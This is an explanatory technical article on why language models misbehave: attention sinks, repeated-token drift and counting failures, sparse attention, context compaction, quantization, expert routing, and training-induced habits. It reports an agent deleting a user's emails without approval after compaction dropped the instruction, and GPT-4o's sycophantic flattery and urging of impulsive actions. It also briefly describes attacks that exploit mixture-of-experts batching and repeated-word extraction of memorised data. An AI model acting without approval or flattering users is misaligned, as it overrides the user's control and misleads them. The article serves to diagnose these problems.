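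Sending less text also helps. Going from 20 retrieved passages to 50 made the input much longer but improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy by only about 1.5% and Claude-1.3's by about 1%. A developer can send fewer passages and put the most relevant ones first or last. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* points out that cutting out the middle of a document is a mistake, because text that a model uses less reliably may still contain the answer. The benefit of reordering may be small in practice. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research which found that position matters little in systems that retrieve passages, because it affects misleading passages as much as helpful ones.

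Finally, a user can ask the model to copy out the relevant sentences before it answers, which puts them at the end of the input, where the model uses text more reliably. If the model copies the right sentences and then answers correctly, it could already find the fact in the middle, and its earlier mistake was in using it. If it copies the wrong sentences, the mistake was in finding the fact.

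## Repeated words and the special role of the first token

A chatbot asked to repeat one word endlessly may write it hundreds of times and then drift into unrelated text. The best-supported explanation involves the first token of the input. In most language models, this token is an attention sink, meaning that it receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning.

### Why spare attention goes to the first token

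A head's attention weights always add up to one, even when no token is useful to the head. This is common, because many heads respond only to something specific, such as an apostrophe, that is absent at most positions.

Suppose the text has 1,000 tokens and a head scores them all at 0. Each token gets 0.1% of the weight, and the head adds the average of a thousand unrelated values to the residual stream. The head avoids this if one token scores much higher than the rest. For the first token to take 99% of the weight, its score s must satisfy:

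eˢ / (eˢ + 999) = 0.99

This gives eˢ = 99 × 999 = 98,901, so s is about 11.5. The other 999 tokens share the remaining 1%. Longer texts need a higher score, about 16.1 for 100,000 tokens.

The head is silent only if the first token's value vector is also close to zero. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens. Its keys are small too, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries, so the scores are still high. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that such a head behaves as if it had a volume control:

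output ≈ (1 − weight on the first token) × (weighted average of the other values)

With 99% of the weight on the first token, the head adds only 1% of what it would otherwise add.

The sink is usually the first token because the causal mask makes it the only token every position can attend to. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites research on diffusion language models, which fill in masked words throughout the text over several rounds instead of working from left to right. Their sinks move from round to round, and hiding them does little harm.

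### What happens without the first tokens

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted models to run through very long conversations without filling up the server's memory. An obvious way to save memory is to keep the stored keys and values of only the most recent tokens. They tried this with Llama 2 13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Perplexity was 5,158 when they kept the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, but 5.40 when they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

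The content of those four tokens hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60.

In the earlier example, removing the first token means the 999 others go from sharing 1% of the attention weight to sharing all of it, so a head that added almost nothing now adds 100 times as much. This happens in many heads at once, which is why the removal is so damaging. The size of the effect varies between models. In a longer test, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 3,360 without its first tokens and 9.59 with four of them, while Falcon 7B's perplexity fell only from 17.90 to 12.12.

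Keeping four early tokens let several models run stably through 4 million tokens, but the models still could not answer questions about text the server had dropped.

For many models, every text begins with a special start token, and a harness that leaves it out can cause the same kind of damage. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, trained small models with and without a start token fixed in first place. In the models trained with it always there, leaving it out raised perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. In the others, the sink formed on whatever token came first, and leaving the start token out made almost no difference. The saved token numbers will show whether the start token was left out.

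### When sinks form, and what they do

Gu and colleagues trained models of about 60 million parameters to see when attention sinks appear. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. Sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 steps into a run of 20,000. Sinks formed with every positional encoding they tested, with no positional encoding, and even when the first token of each training text was random. They did not form when there was too little training data.

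Researchers made two changes to the architecture to test whether sinks arise because attention weights must add up to one. In the first, each head got an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. The sink moved to that key in 73% of heads and disappeared from the first token, where 18% of heads had had one. (OpenAI's gpt-oss has a learned term in the denominator of its softmax that does a similar job.) In the second, a sigmoid function gave each token its own weight between 0 and 1, and the weights didn't have to add up to one. Sinks nearly vanished, but they came back when the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to one. In a larger model with a billion parameters, 2.5% of heads had sinks with the sigmoid, compared with 45% with softmax, and the sigmoid model predicted text almost as well as the softmax version.

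Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop the vectors of different tokens from blending together. If each layer's averaging removed 10% of the difference between two neighbouring tokens' vectors, only 0.02% would be left after 80 layers. If sinks cut the loss to 0.1% per layer, 92% would be left. Real layers do more than average, so this example exaggerates the risk of blending.

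Their evidence comes from several directions:

- In Gemma 7B, changing "greatest" to "best" in a prompt altered the vectors of other tokens much more when the start token was missing.
- One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to an apostrophe when the previous token is one, and otherwise to the start token, which has the smallest value vector.
- Small models trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, and models trained on longer texts formed many more, as the theory predicts.
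- In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model had a strong sink, and 78% in the 405-billion one.

The comparison of Llama models is the weakest of these, because the models differ in more than size, and Gu and colleagues found a clear trend with size in only one of the model families they examined. The sigmoid models also show that sinks are not necessary. A head needs some way to add almost nothing, and training with the softmax produces sinks that allow this.

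*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes research with a rival reading, in which the sink is a place where the model stores information to collect later, and points out that both readings predict the same attention pattern. Most heads in the small models used the extra key with a value of zero, which counts against storage because a head can't collect anything from a zero vector.

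### Repeating one word without end

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the repeated-word failure to the mechanism that creates the sink. In Llama 2 it works like this:

1. Heads in the first attention layer prefer to attend to any token other than the one at their own position. Because of the causal mask, the first token has nothing else to attend to, so it attends to itself. This marks its vector as different from all the others.
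2. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward part react to the mark and make the vector extremely large.
3. Heads in later layers give the token with the large vector most of their attention.

Suppose the input is a short instruction followed by "poem" a thousand times. RoPE rotates queries and keys but not values, so in the first layer every "poem" has the same value vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. A "poem" late in the run therefore gets nearly the same attention output as a "poem" at the start of a text, and the first layer marks it as a first token.

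The instruction dilutes this effect, but less so as repetitions increase. If the instruction has ten tokens and all scores are equal, it receives 9% of the attention weight after 100 repetitions and 1% after 1,000. Yona and colleagues proved that the difference disappears as the run grows, and they observed it shrinking within 500 repetitions in Llama 2.

Gu and colleagues had already found results that fit this when they gave models a text of one repeated token. In Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, the share of heads with a sink on the first token fell from over 90% to zero, because every position now looked like the first. In GPT-2 XL it fell only from 77% to 62%. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so its first token stays different from the copies. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) reports that every position also behaves like a sink in the newer Qwen3-4B when the input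 is one repeated token.

Experiments that changed the model's internals support part of the causal chain. When Yona and colleagues set the sink neurons' output to zero, the vectors of both the start token and the repeated words shrank. They then designed a narrower correction that records a sink neuron's value at the second token, where there is normally no sink, and copies it to all later positions as the model reads the prompt. This leaves the start token's sink in place. With the correction, Llama 1 went on repeating "company" as asked.

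| Model | Repetitions needed to create a sink | Change on five general tests after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | −1.83 to +0.26 points |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | −1.11 to −0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | not reported |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. They are small, but Mistral lost ground on all five tests.

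The circuit explains why the model stops treating the run of repeated words as a repetition, but not what it writes next. Plausibly, a model whose vectors look as they do after a start token writes what usually follows one, which is the opening of a document. In one example, Llama 1 stopped repeating "poem" and began an essay on the United States in the 19th century. Nasr and colleagues, who first described the failure in 2023, found that it sometimes made ChatGPT output text memorised from its training data, which makes it a privacy problem. Yona and colleagues say it is still unclear how the model comes to output the memorised text.

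Their account has other gaps. Repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" does not create sinks in Llama 2, and the behaviour of the first attention layer in step 1 was specific to that model. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that sinks arise in different ways in different architectures, so a correction designed for one model may target a mechanism that another lacks. The models in the table are also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

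When a current chatbot drifts while repeating a word, simpler causes are worth considering first. With random sampling, a model that gives the right word a probability of 99.9% at every step has only a 37% chance of writing it 1,000 times without a slip. Some serving programs also apply a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already written. A useful control is to ask the model to copy a list of 1,000 different words with the same settings. If it copies the list but fails on the repeated word, random slips are an unlikely cause. If it still fails on the repeated word with the penalty switched off, the sink mechanism becomes a good candidate.

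### Counting identical words

The same averaging can make long runs hard to count. If the same ten-token instruction is followed by a run of ones, with equal scores, it has 10/310 of the weight after 300 ones and 10/311 after 301. In BF16, numbers of this size come in steps of 1/4,096, and both fractions round to 132/4,096, so this head does not distinguish the two runs.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that if the influence of position fades with distance, a whole transformer's final vectors for a run of a repeated token and for the same run with one more copy get arbitrarily close as the run grows. Because computers round numbers, the model can't give the two runs different answers once they are long enough. In Gemma 7B, the difference between the vectors was close to the limit of the number format's precision after only about 50 ones. The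 difference shrank much more slowly when the digits varied, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

In tests, Gemini 1.5, a leading model of 2024, often miscounted the ones in a sequence. Its most common answer by far was "100", which suggests that it was estimating the number. Its errors grew with the length of the sequence even when it was asked to work step by step. When a sequence of ones ended in a single zero and Gemini had to name the last digit, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. A hint that the last digit was not necessarily a 1 helped considerably. The hint could help only if the model's vectors still held usable information about the zero, so rounding had not erased it at that length.

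In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small Llama and Qwen models how often a word occurs in a list, and trained linear probes (simple formulas that read one quantity from a vector) to find the count inside the model. The probes recovered the right count almost perfectly at every layer, including the layers where the wrong answer formed. He traced the error to a feed-forward block about nine-tenths of the way through the model, which replaced the count with a fixed wrong answer. Ablating the block changed that answer.

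Both explanations may hold, for different inputs. Barbero and colleagues worked mainly with digits, and Venkatesh found that his block does not act on repeated digits. A probe, like the logit lens, can detect information that the model never uses, but the ablation is independent evidence that the late block matters. To separate the two causes in an open model, a tester could compare the final vectors for 50 and 51 copies. If they are practically equal, the count has been lost, and if they differ, something later in the computation is misusing it. Users of a closed model can avoid both problems by asking for a numbered copy of the list, because the last number the model writes is the count.

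### What changes in models without sinks

If sinks exist because heads need a way to be silent, a model with a direct way to silence them should not form any. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built such models at Alibaba by adding a gate to each head:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Y is the head's output, X is the current vector at that position, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The function σ gives a number between 0 and 1. At x = −4.6 it gives 0.01, which reduces the head's output as much as a score of 11.5 on the first token did in the earlier example. That score has to rise as the text gets longer, but x can stay at −4.6.

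In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. A gate that was the same for every input only reduced it to 36.4%, so the gate has to respond to the text to have its full effect. Placing the gate on the values instead cut the largest numbers in the model's vectors from about 1,053 to 125, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. A sink therefore doesn't require the extremely large vectors in Yona and colleagues' second step.

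Removing sinks improved the models' general ability only slightly. The gated model scored 60.8% instead of 58.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and training was more stable. The large difference appeared on inputs longer than the training texts. Qiu and colleagues trained a smaller pair of models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and the two scored about the same on RULER at that length. They then extended both models' context to 128,000 tokens by adjusting RoPE. At the new length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ordinary one 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suggest that sinks adapt badly when the rotation changes, but say that they have no rigorous explanation.

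These benchmarks do not include repeating a word or counting identical ones, so the effect on those failures can only be inferred. Drifting should become rarer, since the circuit that treats repeated words as first tokens works by making sinks. Counting should remain difficult because the gate acts after the softmax average, and the average of 300 identical values is the same as the average of 301. The causal mask, which is one source of the U-shaped position curve, also remains.

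The sigmoid attention that Gu and colleagues tried might do better at counting, because it adds up the values without dividing by a total. A run of 301 ones gives a larger sum than a run of 300, although later rescaling inside the model could still hide the difference. Qiu and colleagues have released their models, so the part about gated models can be checked by giving a gated model and its ungated counterpart the same repeated-word and counting prompts.

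## Side effects of making large models cheaper to run

Alibaba's researchers added gates to attention to improve a model's performance. Most other changes to attention in deployed models are meant to save memory and computing time, and some can change a model's answers.

### What a long input costs

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so each head computes about L²/2 scores for a text of L tokens. That is 500,000 scores for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million tokens.

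The server's store of keys and values grows in proportion to the text. For a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number, one token takes:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (a key and a value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

That is about 0.33 MB per token, or 328 GB for a million tokens. One user's million-token conversation would fill more than four 80 GB chips, not counting the model's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses this head size, head count and number format for its baseline in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), and calls the arrangement common.

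### Attending to only part of the text

A sliding window is the simplest way to cut the cost of running a model. In gpt-oss-120b, 18 of the 36 layers let a position attend only to the latest 128 tokens. Each of these layers can carry information roughly 127 positions further, so all 18 together reach back about 2,300 tokens. Older tokens can influence the answer only through the other 18 layers.

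DeepSeek's method chooses tokens by their content. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it has three steps:

1. A small added component, the "lightning indexer", gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t.
2. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. Ordinary attention runs on those tokens alone.

The score is:

I(t, s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · max(0, qⱼ · k)

Here k is a short key for token s, and each indexer head j has its own query qⱼ and weight wⱼ, both computed from token t. At 128,000 tokens, the main attention works on 1.6% of the text. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, but it takes much less compute because it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers.

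If the indexer gives a low score to a token needed for the answer, attention can't use that token at that step, however well its key matches the query. To a user, this would look like the tendency of models to overlook information in the middle of long documents, but it should depend more on how the fact is worded than on where it appears.

DeepSeek found little sign of such misses in its own tests. It took an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to imitate full attention, and then trained the whole model for 15,000 steps with the selection switched on. The new model, V3.2-Exp, did about as well as the old one on short and long tasks, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test with long documents. V3.2 was also one of the two models that found nearly every invented fact in the Balzac novels. The comparison with V3.1-Terminus is close to controlled,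 because sparse attention was the only change to the architecture. But the new model also trained on another 944 billion tokens, which could have hidden a small drop in performance.

DeepSeek-V4 saves more memory by merging tokens. One type of layer combines the keys and values of a few neighbouring tokens into one entry, then selects which entries to attend to. Another combines much larger groups and attends to all the resulting entries. Both types keep the most recent tokens unmerged, and *LeanSparse* (2026) describes how the two alternate in the smaller V4-Flash. At a million tokens, the store shrinks to about 2% of the baseline, which in the example above is a reduction from 328 GB to about 6.6 GB.

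A merged entry might lose exact details, such as one digit of an account number. On MRCR, a test in which a model must reproduce one of several similar replies, the scores of DeepSeek's V4 were stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly lower beyond that. At a million tokens, V4-Pro scored 83.5, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3. Without a full-attention version of V4 to compare, nobody can tell whether the merging or the length of the text caused the decline.

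A researcher can test whether selection caused an open model such as V3.2 to miss a fact by checking whether the tokens that state the fact were among the 2,048 selected, forcing them in if they weren't, and asking again. If the answer is now right, selection caused the miss. Switching the whole model to full attention is a less fair test, because the model adapted to the sparse pattern in training. A simple check without access to the model's internals is to shorten the input to fewer than 2,048 tokens. V3.2's selection then leaves nothing out, so an error that persists has another cause.

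### Summarising the conversation

When a conversation approaches the model's maximum input length, the harness has to drop something. Most harnesses have the model summarise the work so far and then start a new input from the summary, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that compaction usually starts at 90% to 95% of the maximum. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that whatever the summary omits can't reach the model in later steps. An assistant that has followed an instruction for an hour may therefore suddenly stop following it.

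Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced a failure of this kind in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked gpt-oss-120b to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". When the conversation reached 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the model then received a scripted message such as "continue". The model deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

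The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Deletions followed in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. When the researchers restarted from the same summaries and mailboxes but repeated the instruction in the first message, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the instruction was therefore a major cause, but something else in the summaries also contributed. In one session, for example, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

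In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions into long conversations and found that on average only 17% survived compaction. In one collection, about 90% survived when the conversation had 10,000 tokens, but fewer survived as it grew longer. A separate program that collected the user's instructions and added them to the summary raised the survival rate above 90%.

Compaction does less damage to the work itself. Salle and colleagues gave several leading models long programming and research tasks, triggering compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller maximum input, scored 0.38 on replicating research papers when compaction came at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it came at 260,000 or later.

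One of the tasks came with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary dropped about one of them, and by the tenth about two were gone. In real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent (a model that carries out a task with tools) can reread its own files to check its progress, but the rules often exist only in the conversation.

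Harnesses differ in how much of a conversation they keep. In the tests by Salle and colleagues, the summary replaced the whole conversation, including the user's first message. The harness in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word, along with the latest action and its result, so a rule in that prompt would be kept, but a rule from a later message might be lost. Some harnesses drop only the model's reasoning. In ordinary chat, DeepSeek-V4's earlier reasoning is dropped when the user sends a new message, but it is kept when the model is using tools. When Salle and colleagues removed old reasoning before each summary, GPT-5.4's score on replicating papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while two other models did as well as before.

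One can test whether compaction caused a behaviour by saving the input from just before and just after compaction, then sending the same next message to both many times. If the behaviour appears only with the summarised input, compaction caused it. Adding the missing sentence to the summary then shows whether that one omission was enough to cause the behaviour.

### Storing weights with fewer bits

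A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. In a simple scheme, a block of weights might share the values from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, so that a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.3. These small errors can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. Rounding on a busy server can do the same, but here the errors are built into the weights, so a low-precision copy may give the same wrong answer every time to a question that the original gets right.

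Average scores usually don't show how much quantization changes a model's behaviour. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), the largest drop in accuracy across five models was 3.1 points. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026), 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by an average of 0.43 points on six benchmarks, yet the most likely next token changed at 8.3% to 12.7% of positions.

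*The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) counts changed answers in two Cloudflare models that choose one option from a list, such as which of 77 kinds of request a bank customer is making. On 31,275 questions, a 4-bit copy of the larger model got six fewer right than the original, because 436 answers became worse and 430 became better.

They also measured how many answers change for other reasons. The table gives the number of changed answers out of 2,400.

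| What changed | Smaller model (9 billion parameters) | Larger model (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from a restart of the server | 0 to 20 | 0 to 22 |
| Serving program, with the original BF16 weights | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batches of 8 requests instead of 1 | 8 | 15 |
| The code for one type of layer | 10 | 14 |
| 8-bit weights | 21 to 51 | 25 to 39 |
| 4-bit weights | 139 | 84 to 136 |

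Using 4-bit weights clearly has the largest effect. Using 8-bit weights sometimes has no more effect than restarting the server, although the highest restart figures come from servers that were already running 4-bit weights. Restarting with the original weights changed at most four answers. These results come from one type of machine and from models that only choose among options, so the rates for a chatbot may differ.

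*Chinese Decision* (2026) also found that 8-bit weights have a small effect. In a check on 1,200 decisions, switching to 8-bit weights changed 0.83% of the answers, the same share as changing the serving software. One changed answer from an 8-bit copy is therefore weak evidence that the lower precision caused it.

The original model's confidence is a clue to why a lower-precision copy makes a mistake. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites research in which 4-bit weights mainly harmed answers to questions where the original was already unsure. If the original was nearly certain of the right answer and the copy gets it wrong, a fault in the copy or its software becomes more likely. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), small models with fewer bits also changed their answers more often when the options were reordered, but the increase was no larger than expected from their lower accuracy.

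A fair test of a low-precision copy against the original uses the same serving program, machine and batch size for both and changes only the weights. It also compares the original with itself after a restart, to show how many answers change even when the weights stay the same. For some models, low precision is part of the original design. DeepSeek trained V4 with its experts' weights in a 4-bit format, so the model could adapt to the rounding. A provider that runs V4's experts at 4 bits is therefore not serving an inferior copy.

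### Sharing experts with other people's requests

Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can process from one batch. Suppose the limit is two, and two tokens from a stranger's request have already filled expert 1. If a token from your request also scores highest for expert 1, it must go to another expert or be processed by none. With a different request in the batch, expert 1 could have processed that token, so someone else's text can change your answer.

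*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes how tokens compete for limited places in each expert in an image model. *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) presents an attack that exploits this competition by searching for text that fills certain experts and causes an error in another request in the same batch. The attack caused no error when the targeted request came first in the batch, because the usual procedure assigns places in order. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) studies a design in which each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from the whole batch, which can leave some tokens with no expert.

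It is unclear whether any current commercial service has this weakness. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions dropping tokens from full experts as a common production method, but doesn't name a service that does it. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) argues that experts should be balanced during training, and that a deployed model should choose experts from the input alone. DeepSeek built V4's software so that a token's output is bit-for-bit identical wherever the token appears in a batch, which rules out competition between requests. Qwen3-235B, the model in the Richard Feynman test, also uses a mixture of experts. Batch-invariant arithmetic alone made its answers identical, so competition for experts can't have caused the earlier variation.

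DeepSeek did document a milder effect. If two expert networks have nearly equal scores for a token, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one processes it. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the company reports that the same input could go to different experts in its serving and training software, which made reinforcement learning unstable. It now records the experts used in serving and makes the training software use the same ones.

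Only someone who controls the batch can tell whether a result changed because requests competed for experts or because of ordinary rounding. They can put the request last in a batch and replace the other requests with different texts of exactly the same length. Rounding depends on the shape of the batch, which stays the same, so a different result would point to competition. If the result changes only with the size of the batch, rounding is the likely cause.

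### Sending easy questions to a smaller model

A model router (separate from the router inside a mixture-of-experts model) sends each question to one of several models, so that easy questions go to a cheap one. If it sends a hard question to the cheap model, the user sees a capable service make a basic mistake. Two wordings of the same question can also go to different models and get answers in different styles.

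Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. None did better than choosing at random between two good models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost, and some did more than ten points worse. The routers' choices were almost unrelated to how hard the questions were. Most routers sent nearly all the questions from a given source to the same model, so an easy mathematics question might go to the same model as a very hard one.

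They trace part of the problem to the goal of getting the most correct answers for the money. In their formula, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability σ(θ − d), where σ is the same function as in the gated models. The gain from using the stronger model is:

gain = σ(θ₁ − d) − σ(θ₂ − d)

Suppose the strong model has ability 2 and the weak one 0. On a question of difficulty 1, they succeed 73% and 27% of the time, so the strong model adds 46 points. On a question of difficulty 4, they succeed 12% and 2% of the time, so it adds only 10. A router that spends its budget efficiently therefore leaves the hardest questions to the weak model, because both would probably fail. It also has a reason to send the strong model questions with short answers, which cost less to answer.

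*The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that 12 routers were 5 to 12 times as likely to pick a model that gave a wrong answer when the question was hard as when it was easy. But *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports on a benchmark in which good routers beat the best single model by combining models with different strengths.

Whether routing caused an odd answer can be tested by sending the same prompt many times through the router and many times to each model by name. If the odd answer comes only from the smaller model, and the router's log shows that the router chose that model, the routing caused it. Anthropic's misrouting in 2025 was a different problem, in which requests reached the right model on the wrong servers.

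### What a customer of a closed model can find out

Many of these comparisons need the weights, the server or the harness's records. Customers of closed models can do less.

| Economy | What a customer can try | What the provider would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Ask about the same fact in a short and a long input | Which parts of the text attention skipped |
| Compaction | Repeat the lost instruction, or continue from the full text in a new session | The summary, if the app hides it |
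| Low-precision weights | Compare answers between dates or hosts | The number format on each server |
| Limits on experts | Repeat the prompt at busy and quiet hours, which can't separate this from rounding | The limits, and the rest of the batch |
| Model routing | Call a named model directly through the API | Which model answered |

The statistical tests that compare a service with a reference copy rarely establish the cause of a difference, because honest providers also use undocumented settings, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids false alarms from hidden system prompts by examining which tools the model calls, which such prompts affect much less than the wording of answers. It detected the model swap in all 630 pairs of models tested, but detecting a swap doesn't show whether a particular odd answer came from the substitute model.

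For most closed models, outsiders can establish that compaction or a visible choice of model caused a behaviour, but they can't distinguish the effects of sparse attention, low precision and limits on experts. A provider could settle many such cases by reporting with each answer the exact model, the number format of its weights and whether the harness had shortened the conversation.

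## Habits that come from training rather than architecture

Rounding, compaction and routing change what a trained model does with a prompt. Other habits are already in the weights when training ends, and can't be predicted from the model's design. For example, if a chatbot keeps mentioning goblins and its system prompt doesn't, the cause must be something it learned, because nothing in the architecture favours goblins over other creatures.

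Training usually has three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer gets a reward score, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The last two stages together are called post-training.

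A developer should suspect training when models of the same design behave differently after different training, or when a habit appears mostly in one condition that was trained separately. For example, an open-weight base model and its chat version have the same tokeniser, layers and attention, so these can't by themselves explain a habit that only the chat version has. The comparison is fair only if both models receive the same text, because the chat version normally runs with a message format that the base model never learned.

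### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch and "gremlin" 52%. The timing of the increase suggests when the problem began but not what caused it, because a new release changes many things at once. The words could also still have been rare, since a rise from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers would be a 175% increase. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming at the time.

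The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This correlation doesn't show that training was the cause, because Nerdy had its own system prompt as well as its own reward in training. The prompt asked for playful language and an appreciation of the world's strangeness, though the published part mentions no creatures. Nerdy's users may also have differed, if people who want a nerdy chatbot ask more questions about fantasy games.

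OpenAI then used its programming agent, Codex, to compare the rewards for answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This is better evidence than the clustering because comparing answers to the same task removes differences between tasks. But answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, which may have raised their scores. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the word itself by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again, but it does not report doing this.

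None of this explained why goblins also appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI tracked the mentions during training, with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. The model's architecture did not change during training, so the rise is strong evidence that training caused the habit. It is weaker evidence about which part of training was responsible. OpenAI applied the reward only to Nerdy answers and concludes that the habit spread from them to the others, but a second influence acting on both would produce the same pattern.

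The company describes a loop that could have spread the habit. The reward favours a playful style, and some playful answers mention goblins, so the model learns to mention them more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers, without the Nerdy prompt, as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the habit again. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. These examples show that the loop was possible, but not how much it contributed.

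OpenAI also made several changes, whose results can say more about cause:

- It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The personality had therefore caused many of the goblins that users saw, though this doesn't separate its prompt from its training.
- GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. The Nerdy prompt was not necessary for the habit.
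- OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. This is the change that would test its explanation, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the April post has no result to report.
- For GPT-5.5 in Codex, it added an instruction against the creatures. This hides the habit and leaves the weights as they were.

OpenAI's account is the most likely one, because it fits the reward, the timing and the spread, and explains the clustering better than any rival. Training two copies of one model, with and without the Nerdy reward, and testing both without the Nerdy prompt would show whether the reward caused the habit. Outsiders can already check one part of the account. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so anyone can send the same prompts with and without it and count how often goblins appear.

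### GPT-4o's flattery

A year earlier, OpenAI had to withdraw an update because of a more serious habit, sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses the term for a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery or agreement. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025 flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

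OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If the two rewards count equally, the honest answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4, but if users' ratings count twice as much, the flattering answer scores higher, 2.2 to 2.0.

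| Weight on main reward | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

Neither reward changed, but with the second set of weights training pushes the model towards flattery.

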